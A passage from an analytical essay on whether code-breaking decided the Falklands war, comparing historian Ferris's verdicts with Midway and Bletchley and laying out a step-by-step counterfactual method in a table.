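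Ferris may have good reason to think it was. GCHQ gave him complete access to its case study of the war, and Jacobs quotes histories from two of Crypto AG's owners that support his view. The CIA's history calls the ability to read Argentine messages critical to Britain's success, and the West German service's says the operation may even have decided the war. But both services were praising their own operation, and MercoPress notes that the CIA history gives no detail about what Britain received.

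### Are Ferris's two verdicts consistent?

Ferris says that intelligence never wins a war on its own, and that Britain could not have won the Falklands war without it. These claims are consistent, because intelligence can be necessary for victory without being sufficient. It is harder to explain why intelligence was necessary in 1982 and not in 1945.

Britain could recover from a mistake much more easily in the Second World War than in the Falklands. If U-boats had sunk more ships in 1942, American yards could have built others, and the Allies could have landed in France a year later. In 1982, Britain had two carriers, no replacements close at hand and a southern winter approaching. A loss of intelligence that would only delay victory in a long war could therefore cause defeat in a ten-week one. Ferris seems to hold a general view of this kind. Business Standard's *Powers of Sigint and Comint*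 (2021) quotes him as writing that such intelligence can give a decisive edge "in a large minority of cases".

His verdicts are therefore consistent, but the evidence for them is not equally good. Historians have argued for decades about what could have replaced Bletchley's intelligence, with most of the records open. In his public case for the Falklands, he concentrates on what GCHQ supplied and says little about what Britain could have done without it. If he applied the same scepticism to both wars, he might still rank GCHQ's contribution in 1982 above Bletchley's, but he would have to treat "could not have won" as a judgement about risk.

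### The results side by side

| Step | Midway | The Falklands |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Without JN-25, the Americans do not sink four carriers in June 1942 | Without decrypts, Argentina still holds Stanley at the end of June 1982 |
| 2. Choose the world | The Japanese change their cipher on 8 May instead of 27 May | Hourly keys defeat GCHQ and its allies from 3 April |
| 3. Look for substitutes | Patrol aircraft, but too late to bring up carriers | Submarines, Sea Harriers and local radio listening, all weak at finding ships |
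| 4. Follow the decrypts | Clear as far as the positions of the American carriers; then scouting and luck | Clear for *Belgrano*; the wind, not decrypts, stopped the air attack |
| 5. Compare with and without | Partial: radio silence after 27 May, and Theobald in the Aleutians | Not possible without fuller records |
| 6. Find a natural experiment | None found | Hourly keys might provide one |
| 7. Use a model | Only a rough calculation | Only a rough calculation |
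| 8. Judge the whole war | Probably a later and costlier Allied victory | Greater risk of defeat; necessity not shown |

For Midway, the gaps in steps 6 and 7 are likely to remain. There was only one battle, and no unrelated rule decided whether Nimitz had the decrypts. A modeller could simulate the fighting on 4 June, but would have to guess where the American carriers would have been without the decrypts, and the result depends mainly on that.

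The gaps in the Falklands case come mostly from gaps in the public records. A historian who knew when each message was intercepted, when GCHQ solved it and when a commander received it could compare Argentine moves that Britain knew about in advance with those it didn't. The hourly keys look especially promising for this, because code-breakers might solve one hour's messages but have too little text to solve the next hour's. But the Argentines presumably sent more messages when the fighting was heaviest, so the hours that GCHQ could read would also have been the most dangerous. A fair comparison would have to allow for that, as Oehlen's did for the U-boat keys.
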